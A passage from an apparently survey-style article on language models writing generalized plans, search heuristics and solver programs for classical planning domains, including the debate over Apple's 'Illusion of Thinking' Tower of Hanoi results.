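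A model may still recall a planning domain after its names are changed. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized a domain from its structure alone. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) also had models write Python programs, and found that planning sometimes improved when meaningless symbols replaced the names.

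### Larger tasks and unusual ones

Larger held-out tasks can expose faults that a few small tests miss. A program may handle two cars but not 50, or may become too slow as tasks grow. In Stein and colleagues' collection, the debugging tasks for Logistics had 12 objects on average, while the largest held-out task had 438. An A* planner with an admissible heuristic solved only 53% of the held-out tasks within 45 seconds, while a planner that does not seek optimal plans solved 95%.

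But the held-out tasks usually come from the same generator as the small ones and follow the same hidden conventions. Stein and colleagues read the programs with perfect scores, which covered 12 domains for GPT-4o and 14 for DeepSeek. They concluded that each program solves every task its generator can produce, whatever the size. They also describe solvable tasks outside the generator's range on which GPT-4o's programs would fail:

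- In Ferry, a car is already on board at the start, or the goal says where the ferry must end up.
- In Logistics, a package starts inside a truck.
- In Miconic, the floors have names that do not follow the pattern "f1-b0". The programs read the building from the name instead of working it out from the facts.

GPT-4's 2023 program for Delivery has a similar limit. In the full rules, some houses are unsafe, meaning the robot can enter them but never leave. The robot could still serve one such house by going there last, but the program skips them all.

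A proof can cover every task that meets stated conditions. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write generalized plans in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The model also had to prove that, for every valid start state and goal, each action in the plan is legal and the last one reaches the goal. It succeeded in 12 of 13 domains, including Blocksworld, Miconic and Spanner. In the remaining domain, Transport, its program solved all the easy and medium competition tasks, but the model found no proof.

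The researchers gave the model strategies that they had already checked, so the experiment does not test whether the model could find them itself. They also had to write down the conditions that make a task valid. If those conditions require every car to start on land, the proof does not cover tasks in which a car starts on the ferry.

### Valid but inefficient plans

Solve rates and these proofs don't measure plan length. DeepSeek's Blocksworld program puts every block on the table before it builds the required stacks. If ten blocks already form the right tower, it takes the tower apart and rebuilds it in 36 actions, although none are needed. On tasks where the researchers could compare lengths, plans from the best DeepSeek programs averaged 1.43 times the optimal length, and plans from the best GPT-4o programs averaged 2.19 times.

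In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) aimed for short plans. Their system keeps a collection of programs and scores each by the average length of its plans on five to ten training tasks. It shows GPT-4o several programs with their scores and asks for a better one that combines and changes them. After every ten new programs, it keeps the best ten overall, and repeats this for ten generations.

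The researchers tested the final program on 30 new tasks in each of eight domains. They scored each solved task by dividing the length of the shortest plan found by any method by the length of the program's plan, so the best score is 1. Unsolved tasks scored 0. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks solved and this score. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, had 30 minutes per task.

| Domain | GPT-4o with Silver and colleagues' method | GenePlan | Fast Downward |
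|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 100 / 1.00 | 100 / 1.00 | 100 / 1.00 |
| Hiking | 100 / 0.55 | 100 / 0.89 | 100 / 0.89 |
| Ferry | 100 / 0.92 | 100 / 0.95 | 100 / 0.95 |
| Gripper | 100 / 0.90 | 100 / 0.99 | 100 / 0.96 |
| Miconic | 0 / 0.00 | 100 / 0.98 | 100 / 0.99 |
| Delivery | 100 / 0.75 | 100 / 0.94 | 87 / 0.70 |
| Trading | 100 / 0.88 | 100 / 0.92 | 93 / 0.93 |
| Research | 100 / 0.11 | 100 / 0.71 | 100 / 1.00 |

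The 0.75 for Delivery is what a program would get if it returned to the home base after every house, since 3n/4n = 0.75.

The Research domain, one of two that Murray and colleagues invented, has the largest gap between solving a task and solving it well. In this domain, advisors teach papers to researchers, who run experiments and write up projects. The older GPT-4 solved every task but scored only 0.06, so its plans were typically about 16 times as long as the best known ones. The starting program shown in the paper repeats the same lesson for each of an advisor's students, although one lesson reaches them all. It also has every researcher on a project run every experiment, although each experiment needs to be run only once. GenePlan's final program removes both kinds of repetition.

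The improvement depended on the scores. When Murray and colleagues gave every program the same score, the average result was about 0.56, compared with 0.91 for the full system. They also tried replacing the PDDL definition in the prompt with a summary in words. The summary worked slightly better for Ferry and Delivery, but the solve rate for Miconic fell from 100% to 0%. When they removed all meaningful names, GenePlan solved no problems in any domain.

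For Hiking, GenePlan improved the plans by switching to search. The first program follows a marked trail to the goal, although shorter routes exist. The final one explores the map in the style of A*, with a heuristic that always equals 1 and so gives no guidance, but the map is small enough for this to work. Stein and colleagues' GPT-4o program for Transport also uses breadth-first search to find a route between two places, but it still needs a strategy for deciding which package to move next.

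Some domains have no known simple strategy. In Sokoban, one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. GenePlan produced a search program for it that solved no tasks, while Fast Downward solved most. When Silver and colleagues asked GPT-4 about Sokoban, it correctly answered that no simple program exists, but they suspect it was repeating its training data. It did not recognize the same difficulty in Slitherlink, another logic puzzle. For such domains, Murray and colleagues suggest keeping an existing search algorithm and having the model write only parts of it, such as the heuristic.

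## Programs that guide a planner, and checks on a stated property

When a model writes only the heuristic, a trusted planner can work out which actions are legal, keep track of the states and apply the goal test, so any plan it returns is valid, however bad the heuristic is. A bad heuristic only slows the search by sending it in the wrong direction. Researchers therefore score these programs by the number of tasks the planner solves within a time limit.

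Most of the experiments use greedy best-first search, which resembles A* but ignores the cost of the route so far and always expands the state with the lowest heuristic estimate. It does not guarantee an optimal plan, so the heuristic need not be admissible. Given enough time and memory, it would find a plan even with a useless heuristic, unless the heuristic wrongly marks a state as hopeless by giving it an estimate of infinity. If the planner discards that state, the search may miss the only solution.

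A model that writes the whole solver can introduce more serious errors than one that writes only a heuristic. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* tested solvers written by GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 100 combinatorial problems. Prompts that asked for an efficient search made the solvers only 3% to 12% faster at the median, and correctness dropped sharply on some problems, partly because the models sometimes replaced a complete search with a local approximation. A model that writes only a heuristic cannot make this mistake because it does not change the search.

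### Twenty-five heuristics per domain

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, tested this division of work on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They presented the study at NeurIPS 2025. For each domain, the procedure was as follows:

1. The researchers sent the same prompt to a model 25 times and got 25 heuristics, each written in Python.
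2. A greedy best-first search used each heuristic on a set of training tasks, with five minutes per task.
3. The researchers kept the heuristic that solved the most training tasks and broke ties by speed.
4. The search then used that heuristic on 90 test tasks, many of them far larger. In Blocksworld, the test tasks had up to 488 blocks.

The tie-break score for a task solved in t seconds was 1 − log t / log 300. A solution scored 0.60 after ten seconds, 0.19 after 100 seconds, and 0 at the five-minute limit. The model never received feedback.

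The prompt contained the PDDL definition of the domain, the smallest and largest training tasks, and heuristics for two other domains, a perfect one for Gripper and a simple one for Logistics. It also showed how Pyperplan, the Python planner that would run the code, stores states and unchanging facts, and included some of Pyperplan's source code and a checklist of common mistakes.

The table gives the number of test tasks solved, out of 90 per domain. All the results come from Pyperplan. The second column is for search without guidance, and the third is for search guided by FF, a standard heuristic from 2001 that works in any domain. FF solves an easier version of the task, in which actions never make a fact false, and uses the length of that solution as its estimate.

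| Domain | No guidance | FF | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 6 | 24 | 35 | 37 | 45 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 17 | 32 | 14 | 55 | 22 |
| Floortile | 1 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Miconic | 30 | 74 | 90 | 88 | 64 | 90 |
| Rovers | 12 | 28 | 32 | 39 | 34 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 24 | 31 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 69 | 70 |
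| Transport | 8 | 29 | 42 | 57 | 42 | 59 |
| Total (of 720) | 120 | 243 | 296 | 305 | 343 | 373 |

Every model's heuristics beat FF in total, but all four models did worse than FF in Floortile, where robots paint tiles and must not block their own way. In Sokoban, the choice of heuristic hardly mattered.

The Spanner domain shows what a domain-specific heuristic can add. FF did no better than unguided search in this domain. In FF's simplified version of the task, a spanner can be reused after tightening a nut, so one spanner seems to be enough for all the nuts. The heuristic that Corrêa and colleagues print for Spanner instead matches spanners to nuts.

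They also compared their results with Fast Downward, a planner written in C++ that examines states up to 669 times as fast as Pyperplan in some domains. Fast Downward solved 324 tasks with the best of its standard heuristics. A method that learns a heuristic for each domain from training tasks solved 371, almost as many as the 373 solved with DeepSeek R1's heuristics. Generating all 200 heuristics cost $0.25 with DeepSeek V3 and $6.12 with DeepSeek R1.

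The models had probably seen most of these domains in training, and people have published heuristics for some of them. In their conference slides, Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the results are "not only memorization". They base this partly on Rod-Rings, a domain nobody had released publicly. OpenAI's o3 wrote a heuristic for it that solved 58 tasks, while FF in Fast Downward solved 59. Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in Blocksworld with random characters, and the generated heuristic still solved 40 of the 90 tasks.

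Without meaningful names, GPT-4 and GenePlan produced hardly any working generalized plans, so the Blocksworld figure is high by comparison. The search may explain part of the difference, because it can succeed even with a mediocre heuristic, while a generalized plan with one wrong step fails. But search without guidance solved only six of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks, so the heuristic must have contained useful information about the domain.

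### Changing the prompt one part at a time

SearchBench changed several parts of the prompt at once, whereas Corrêa and colleagues changed one part at a time. For each version, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking generate 25 new heuristics per domain. In the table below, "best" is the total using the best of the 25 heuristics for each domain, chosen after the test, and "average" is the total for an average heuristic. The last column counts failed heuristics out of 200.

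| Prompt | Best | Average | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 423 | 267.0 | 64 |
| Simplified instructions | 359 | 242.5 | 57 |
| No PDDL domain | 368 | 237.3 | 52 |
| No checklist | 382 | 260.0 | 57 |
| No PDDL tasks | 401 | 261.5 | 42 |
| No planner code | 401 | 270.0 | 97 |
| No example of a state | 402 | 253.7 | 68 |
| No example of the unchanging facts | 404 | 243.8 | 57 |
| Example heuristics replaced by a domain-independent one | 404 | 263.2 | 64 |

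The best score fell with every change, and the researchers conclude that every part of the prompt helps. This is less certain for the smaller differences, because the best of 25 programs depends partly on luck. A second run of the full prompt might have differed from 423 by about 20 tasks. The averages are probably more stable, and four of the changes moved them by less than 3%.

The instructions and the PDDL domain definition, which contains the rules of the puzzle, had the clearest effects. Even without the definition, the best heuristics solved 368 tasks. The model was still given two tasks and an example state, and may have recognized the domain from them.

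Removing the domain, the PDDL tasks or the checklist from the prompt led to fewer failures but worse heuristics. This is surprising for the checklist, which the researchers wrote to prevent common errors. Judging the prompts by the share of programs that run would favor the one without the PDDL tasks, which had the fewest failures, over the full prompt.

Removing the planner's code had the opposite effect. Nearly half the programs failed, presumably because the model had to guess how to read the planner's data, but the average rose slightly. The failed programs cannot all be counted as zero in the average, because if 97 of the 200 solved nothing, the others would have to average about 524 for the overall average to be 270, and even the best reached only 401. Either the average leaves out failed programs, or many of them failed on only some tasks.

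None of these versions tested comments or a request for reasoning. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) do ask for reasoning in comments. In hierarchical planning, the planner uses supplied recipes to break a large task into smaller ones. They tell the model to begin the file by naming the domain's bottleneck and listing two or three separate lower bounds on the remaining cost. The heuristic should then return the largest, which is still a lower bound if each of them is. SearchBench's example comments gave reasons for a single heuristic, whereas this prompt has the model consider several before it writes the code.

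### Choosing from the pool

Results on training tasks were a poor guide to the best heuristic. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, given the full prompt, generated 25 heuristics per domain. The best of these could solve 423 test tasks in total, but the ones that Corrêa and colleagues selected solved 305. An average heuristic solved 267, so the selection achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement over the average.

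A likely reason is that the training tasks were too easy. The best of the 25 heuristics solved nearly all of them, so their scores must have been close together. The tie-break then favors speed on small tasks, which may be a poor predictor of performance on tasks with hundreds of objects. Harder training tasks might separate the candidates better, but each would take longer to run.

Increasing the number of generated heuristics from one to five gave the largest gain. With a single heuristic per domain, results varied widely, and the standard deviation of the total was as high as 94 tasks.

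The same selection method works better with a newer model. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) repeated it with Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*. On the original eight domains, the selected heuristics solved 449 of the 720 tasks, compared with 373 for DeepSeek R1. The newer test was apparently also harder, since FF solved 218 tasks in it and 243 in the older test.

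### Planners without PDDL, and other variations

Some problems are awkward to describe in PDDL, such as those with complicated numerical conditions. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2026) write the problem as ordinary code, with a function that generates the successors of a state. The model reads this code and writes a heuristic, which a standard search then uses. An earlier version, *LLM-Generated Heuristics for AI Planning* (2025), describes heuristics that the model writes in Rust for a single problem rather than a whole domain. In many domains, these did better than standard domain-independent heuristics.

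This requires a new heuristic for every problem, so the work grows with the number of problems. The guarantee also holds only if the code describes the rules correctly. If a person writing that code makes the kind of mistake that the models made in AutoToS, the planner will return plans that are valid only under the wrong rules.

*Personalized Medication Planning via Direct Domain Modeling* applies this approach to choosing drug treatments. Earlier planners could handle at most seven medications, which is too few for clinical use. With the rules written as code and a generated heuristic for each problem, the planner could handle at least 28.

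A model can also write a policy, a program that picks the next action in each state. Chen, Zenn and colleagues had models write policies in Python that are provably sound with respect to the PDDL rules, so the resulting plans need no separate validator. Within fixed limits on time and memory, the policies solved more problems than conventional planners. However, soundness only rules out illegal actions, so a policy with no search to fall back on may still loop without reaching the goal.

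Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, instead looked for heuristics that, like FF, work in any domain. A model repeatedly altered existing heuristics written in C++, and the system kept a varied set of the results, sorted by how fast and how informative they were. The best ones outperformed the strongest heuristics designed by people.

### A heuristic that never gets stuck

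Researchers can use the number of tasks solved to compare two heuristics, but not to find out what is wrong with either. Pereira and colleagues replaced this score with a precise requirement. When a heuristic violated the requirement, they showed the model a state where it did so.

The requirement concerns hill climbing, which is even simpler than greedy best-first search. Hill climbing repeatedly moves from the current state to a successor with a lower estimate until it reaches a goal. It keeps no list of alternatives and never backs up, so it fails if no successor has a lower estimate.

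A heuristic h is "direct" for a task if hill climbing can never get stuck, whichever improving successor it picks. To define this exactly, take every solvable non-goal state that the search could reach from the start through actions that each lower the estimate. For every such state s:

- At least one successor s′ must have h(s′) < h(s).
- Every successor with a lower estimate must be a goal or a state from which a goal is still reachable.

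With a direct heuristic, hill climbing must reach a goal. The estimate falls at every step, so the search never visits a state twice. The number of states is finite, so the search has to end, and it can end only at a goal because it never gets stuck.

A direct heuristic need not be admissible, since multiplying it by ten leaves it direct but may make it greatly overestimate the remaining cost. A heuristic that is zero everywhere is admissible but not direct, because hill climbing gets stuck with it immediately. A direct heuristic also doesn't guarantee a short plan.

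In one of Pereira and colleagues' examples, a Blocksworld task starts with block 1 on block 2 and block 3 on block 4, and the goal is to swap the two upper blocks. The model's first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, subtracted one if the arm was holding a block, and added two for blocks in each other's way. But it detected the conflict in this task only after the arm had lifted one of the blocks.

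| State | First heuristic | Final heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 + 2 = 6 |
| After lifting block 1 or block 3 | 2 × 2 − 1 + 2 = 5 | 2 × 2 − 1 + 2 = 5 |

With the first heuristic, both possible actions raise the estimate from 4 to 5, so hill climbing gets stuck before it moves anything. The final heuristic detects the conflict at the start, and either action lowers the estimate from 6 to 5. The shortest plan takes six actions because the arm must put one block on the table before it can place the other. The first heuristic's estimate of 4 was too low, but A* could still have found a plan with it.

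### Finding a counterexample and using it

To check a heuristic, a script runs a depth-first search from the start state of each training task. The search follows every action that lowers the heuristic's estimate and ignores the rest. If it reaches a non-goal state with no improving successor, the script reports that state, its estimate, and the estimates of all its successors, then stops without checking the remaining tasks. If the search finds no violation within 30 seconds, the heuristic passes that task.

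The first prompt is the one Corrêa and colleagues used, and it doesn't mention the direct property. After a failure, the model receives the definition of the property, the failed task, the counterexample, and all its earlier heuristics with how each one failed. It can make up to ten repairs. AutoToS also gives the model a state where its code went wrong, but a person has to supply most of the test states, whereas here the search finds them.

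In one Blocksworld run, the first heuristic passed five of the 99 training tasks and failed the sixth. In the state the search reported, the arm was holding a block and the heuristic's estimate was 3. Putting the block on the table raised the estimate to 4, and stacking it on another block raised it to 6. The second heuristic passed 16 tasks before it failed, the third 17 and the fourth 73.

Errors involving dead ends are harder to repair. In Sokoban, a player who pushes a box into a corner may still have many legal moves but can no longer win. A faulty heuristic's value can keep falling for several moves after the bad push, and the search reports only the state where it stops falling. The model then has to work out which earlier move was wrong. This may be one reason Sokoban needed more repairs than any other domain.

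### Results and cost

Pereira and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the eight domains from the earlier study plus Ferry and Satellite. Each test task had a five-minute limit. The table shows how many of the 90 tasks in each domain the planner solved. The figures for direct heuristics are averages over three runs, and the last column gives the average number of heuristics the model wrote per run.

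| Domain | Best of 25, greedy search | Best of 25, hill climbing | Direct, hill climbing | Heuristics written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 84 | 90 | 77.3 | 2.3 |
| Childsnack | 58 | 70 | 71.7 | 2.0 |
| Ferry | 67 | 71 | 72.3 | 2.0 |
| Floortile | 30 | 0 | 40.7 | 8.3 |
| Miconic | 83 | 7 | 90.0 | 1.7 |
| Rovers | 44 | 12 | 42.7 | 2.3 |
| Satellite | 57 | 60 | 55.7 | 2.3 |
| Sokoban | 30 | 0 | 30.0 | 9.0 |
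| Spanner | 66 | 79 | 75.0 | 1.3 |
| Transport | 54 | 41 | 68.0 | 2.3 |
| Total (of 900) | 573 | 430 | 623.3 | 3.4 (average) |

The direct heuristics solved about 50 more tasks than the older method with greedy search. FF solved 298 tasks with greedy search and 30 with hill climbing.

Some of the improvement comes from hill climbing itself, which uses little memory and examines few states. The older heuristics weren't designed for it, but in five of the ten domains they solved more tasks with hill climbing than with greedy search. With the better search chosen in advance for each domain, the older heuristics would have solved 611 tasks, only 12 fewer than the direct heuristics. The direct property mainly adds reliability. In Floortile, Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban, hill climbing with the older heuristics solved almost nothing.

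The new method also needed fewer heuristics, 3.4 per run compared with 25. In five of the ten domains, at least one run succeeded with the first heuristic, before the model had seen any counterexample. Gemini 3.1 Pro can evidently write a direct heuristic for some domains without being told to, and the check is then needed only to determine when to stop.

Pereira and colleagues report an even larger reduction in the time needed to evaluate the heuristics, from 206.25 hours of computing per domain to 10.75 minutes, a factor of about 1,150. But 206.25 hours is exactly how long 25 heuristics would take on 99 training tasks if every attempt used its full five minutes, so it looks like an upper limit, while the 10.75 minutes is an average. Many attempts must have finished much sooner, so the real reduction is probably smaller. It is probably still large, because the new check rejects a bad heuristic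 at its first violation.

The researchers tested whether the counterexamples mattered by running the same repair loop with different feedback. They told the model which training task its heuristic had failed to solve and how many states the search had examined. The resulting heuristics solved 572.7 tasks with greedy search, about the same as the best of 25, and 412.3 with hill climbing.

This comparison supports the method but does not isolate the effect of the counterexamples. The alternative prompt asked for heuristics that solve more tasks with greedy search, not heuristics suited to hill climbing. A better-controlled comparison would state the direct property in both prompts and show the failing state in only one.

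Similar feedback has helped outside planning. Karimi Babaahmadi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, showed a model cases where its heuristic did badly, explained why, and let it specialize in different kinds of input. The resulting heuristics had worst-case performance about 28 times better than those from FunSearch, an earlier method that improves programs using scores.

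### What passing the check proves

A depth-first search that finishes without finding a violation proves that the heuristic is direct for that training task. This is much stronger evidence than one successful run of hill climbing, which follows a single route, because the search checks every route that hill climbing could have taken.

If the search runs out of time before finding a violation, the heuristic passes, even though some states may remain unchecked. Pereira and colleagues chose this rule because even a fairly small task can have an enormous number of improving routes. The rule gives slow heuristics an advantage, because the search examines fewer states in 30 seconds and is less likely to find a violation.

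Even a complete check of all 99 training tasks proves nothing about tasks outside the training set, so the evidence for unseen tasks comes from the test runs. Only one of the 2,700 test runs, in Floortile, ended because hill climbing got stuck. Pereira and colleagues call the heuristics "effectively direct" on the test tasks.

However, about 830 of those 2,700 runs found no plan, and all but one of these reached the time limit. Hill climbing had not got stuck by then, but it might have later. The researchers find the Sokoban result especially striking because no run got stuck, but 180 of the 270 Sokoban runs reached the time limit without finding a plan. Each successful run followed only one route, so other routes may contain violations.

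These gaps matter little to a user who only wants a plan, since the planner still never returns an invalid one, but they matter more to someone who wants to rely on hill climbing to always find a plan. Guaranteeing that would require a proof about the heuristic's code that covers every task in the domain, like the Lean proofs that Stein, Jain and colleagues obtained for generalized plans. Pereira and colleagues suggest using theorem provers powered by language models for this, but they note that unrestricted Python is hard to verify.

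## Writing a search program versus searching in text

A model that writes only a heuristic leaves the searching to a planner, while a model that writes out the plan itself has to do any searching in text. Researchers argued publicly in 2025 over how much this difference matters, mostly using the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never managed to list the moves for eight disks, but it could apparently write a program that solves the puzzle for 15.

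In Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for 15. A short function can list them all:

```python
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n == 0:
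        return []
    return (hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
            + [(n, source, target)]
            + hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source))
```

The function moves the smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest one, and then puts the smaller ones back on top. It never tries a move and takes it back, so it is a generalized plan and not a search program. A breadth-first search would also work, but with 15 disks it might have to examine as many as 3¹⁵ states, or about 14 million, because each disk can be on any of three pegs.

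### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve four puzzles by listing the moves, without running code. They focused on reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. A simulator checked every list. One illegal move made the answer wrong, but the solution did not have to be the shortest.

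| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat | Grows roughly in line with n; 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Combine two stacks of blocks into one, in a new order | Grows roughly in line with n |

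In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and all the models failed on the largest. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 gave a correct list of moves in 18% of its attempts with eight disks and in about zero with nine. The reasoning models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then less as they neared the size at which they failed, although most were far below their length limits.

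Puzzles that took more moves were not always harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. It made its first mistake in River Crossing at about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

In another experiment, the researchers put an algorithm for the puzzle into the prompt. This made little difference to the models' performance in Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and they concluded that the models have trouble both finding a method and carrying it out.

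The evidence for this is better in Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm uses the same procedure as the function above. The algorithm for Checker Jumping is a depth-first search. With two checkers of each colour, the board starts as R R _ B B. Red checkers may move only right and blue ones only left, by sliding into the space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. If a model follows the algorithm and tries the positions from left to right, its first two moves give R _ R B B and then _ R R B B, where nothing can move. The model still has to do the whole search in text, including backing out of dead ends like this one, so it is not surprising that the algorithm did not help.

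### A program instead of a list

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. In the reply's best-known experiment, Lawsen asked four models for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy", with answers of under 5,000 tokens (word pieces). A complete list of moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens, at about ten per move.

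This is weak evidence about the original failures. Lawsen gives no exact success rate and says the budget was too small to run enough trials. The reply describes the four models as the ones Apple tested, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in both studies. The Lua function is also one of the most familiar examples in programming, so a model could write it from memory.

Lawsen also argued that the lists were too long for the models' output limits. But by the reply's corrected estimate, which no longer assumes that models repeat the whole list at every step, 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks, and a list for eight disks needs only about 2,550. In another replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long, and Lawsen suggests that models often choose to stop early. Stopping early could explain an unfinished list but not an illegal move. In a response added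 to their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no answer reached a limit of 30,000 tokens and concludes that output limits were not the main constraint in Tower of Hanoi.

Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The Apple study by Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. They have since removed the cases, but describe them only as less suitable for testing planning. They say their conclusion still holds because the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

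Another complaint was that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder than finding any solution, while the checker also accepted longer ones. The prompt printed in the revised Apple paper no longer asks for the shortest solution.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also blamed the experimental set-up and called the collapse an "agentic gap".

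### Shorter steps and solvable puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each configuration ten times. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position the model had reached. The model still did badly from about eight disks, so the length of a single answer cannot have been the only problem. Results got worse when two copies of the model took turns and discussed the moves. The pair had trouble with as few as four disks and often moved back and forth without making progress.

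On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a four-person boat when tested only on solvable puzzles. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, where the models in the Apple study had failed with three pairs. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat.

The puzzle with 100 pairs takes 197 crossings but needs no search. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and these two steps repeat until everyone is across. No actor is ever without their own agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, only one pair could cross at a time if every pair stayed together, and that pair would have to bring the boat back. A solver therefore has to split pairs up without breaking the rule, which leaves few legal routes.

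### Many small errors

A model can know the right method and still make a mistake in a long list. Suppose it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that a whole Tower of Hanoi solution is right is then p raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
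| 10 | 1,023 | Less than 0.01% | 36% |

A model that gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time would seem to fail suddenly at about eight disks, even though it uses the same method as it does for seven. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't remove this problem, because all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle still have to be right.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests an explanation of this kind. The researchers asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution and gave them a rule for choosing which disk to move: write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so disk 3 moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a formula in which small random errors build up. The researchers take this as evidence against explaining the collapse as a failure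 of reasoning.

A good fit does not rule out other explanations, and one of Apple's results is hard to reconcile with a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. A constant rate would put the first mistake at about the same point in both cases. Shojaee and colleagues also turned off random sampling for DeepSeek-R1, and it still failed at about the same sizes or earlier, so random word choice did not cause the collapse. The model could still have made small errors, because its most likely next word can also be wrong.

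*LEAD* (2026) uses a format that could help separate these causes. The model gets the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and has to write both the next move and the state it produces. A wrong move means the model misapplied the strategy, while a right move with a wrong state means it lost track of the puzzle. A computer running the Lua function makes neither mistake, which probably explains much of why a program succeeds where a list fails.

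### Who does the planning

Models did much better on SearchBench when they wrote programs. GPT-4 solved about 1% of the puzzles in text and 57% by writing A* programs with retries. People disagree about whether the higher score measures planning.

On one view, the computer does the planning and the model only describes the problem. Shojaee and colleagues use this view to defend their ban on code, which they compare to a mathematics exam where students must integrate by hand. Software could give the answer at once, but the teacher already knows it and wants to see whether the student understands. Shojaee and colleagues add that standard programs for their four puzzles are probably in the models' training data.

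Borazjanizadeh and colleagues argue for SearchBench that writing a program is a harder test than solving a puzzle in text. A model can solve one puzzle by luck or by remembering its solution, while a program has to work from any state the search might reach. Lawsen similarly argues that a good test should distinguish "reasoning from typing", and that a correct function shows the model understands the solution even if it can't type out 32,767 moves.

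Both views are too general, because the division of work depends on what the model has to write:

| The model writes | What it must do with the rules | Where the method comes from | Who tracks states | Who backtracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of moves | Apply them to each state it reaches | The model | The model | The model, if necessary |
| A successor function and a goal test | State them for every possible state | A standard search algorithm | The computer | The computer |
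| A complete A* program | State them for every possible state | The model, which may remember A* but needs a suitable heuristic | The computer | The computer |
| A generalized plan | Build them into a strategy | The model | The computer | Usually nobody |

The first view fits Thought of Search well, because a standard algorithm finds the path to the goal, while the second fits generalized plans better, because the model has to devise the strategy. SearchBench falls somewhere between them, because the A* algorithm is standard but a good heuristic requires some insight into the particular puzzle. Many of GPT-4's programs went wrong in the heuristic.

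A model that can write a general program for solving a type of puzzle often cannot solve a single such puzzle in text, because writing the program does not require all the same abilities. A model that cannot keep track of 255 moves may still describe the rules perfectly, just as a programmer can write a chess program that plays better than the programmer does. Success at one task is therefore poor evidence of ability at the other.

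### New instances of a familiar game

The Countdown game shows how far apart the two abilities can be, and how much of a score in text may come from memory. Countdown is a general form of the 24 Game, in which the player gets any quantity of numbers and any target. Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan (2025), in *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging*, created new instances in three steps:

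1. Choose a list of starting numbers.
2. Combine them at random until one number is left, and repeat this many times.
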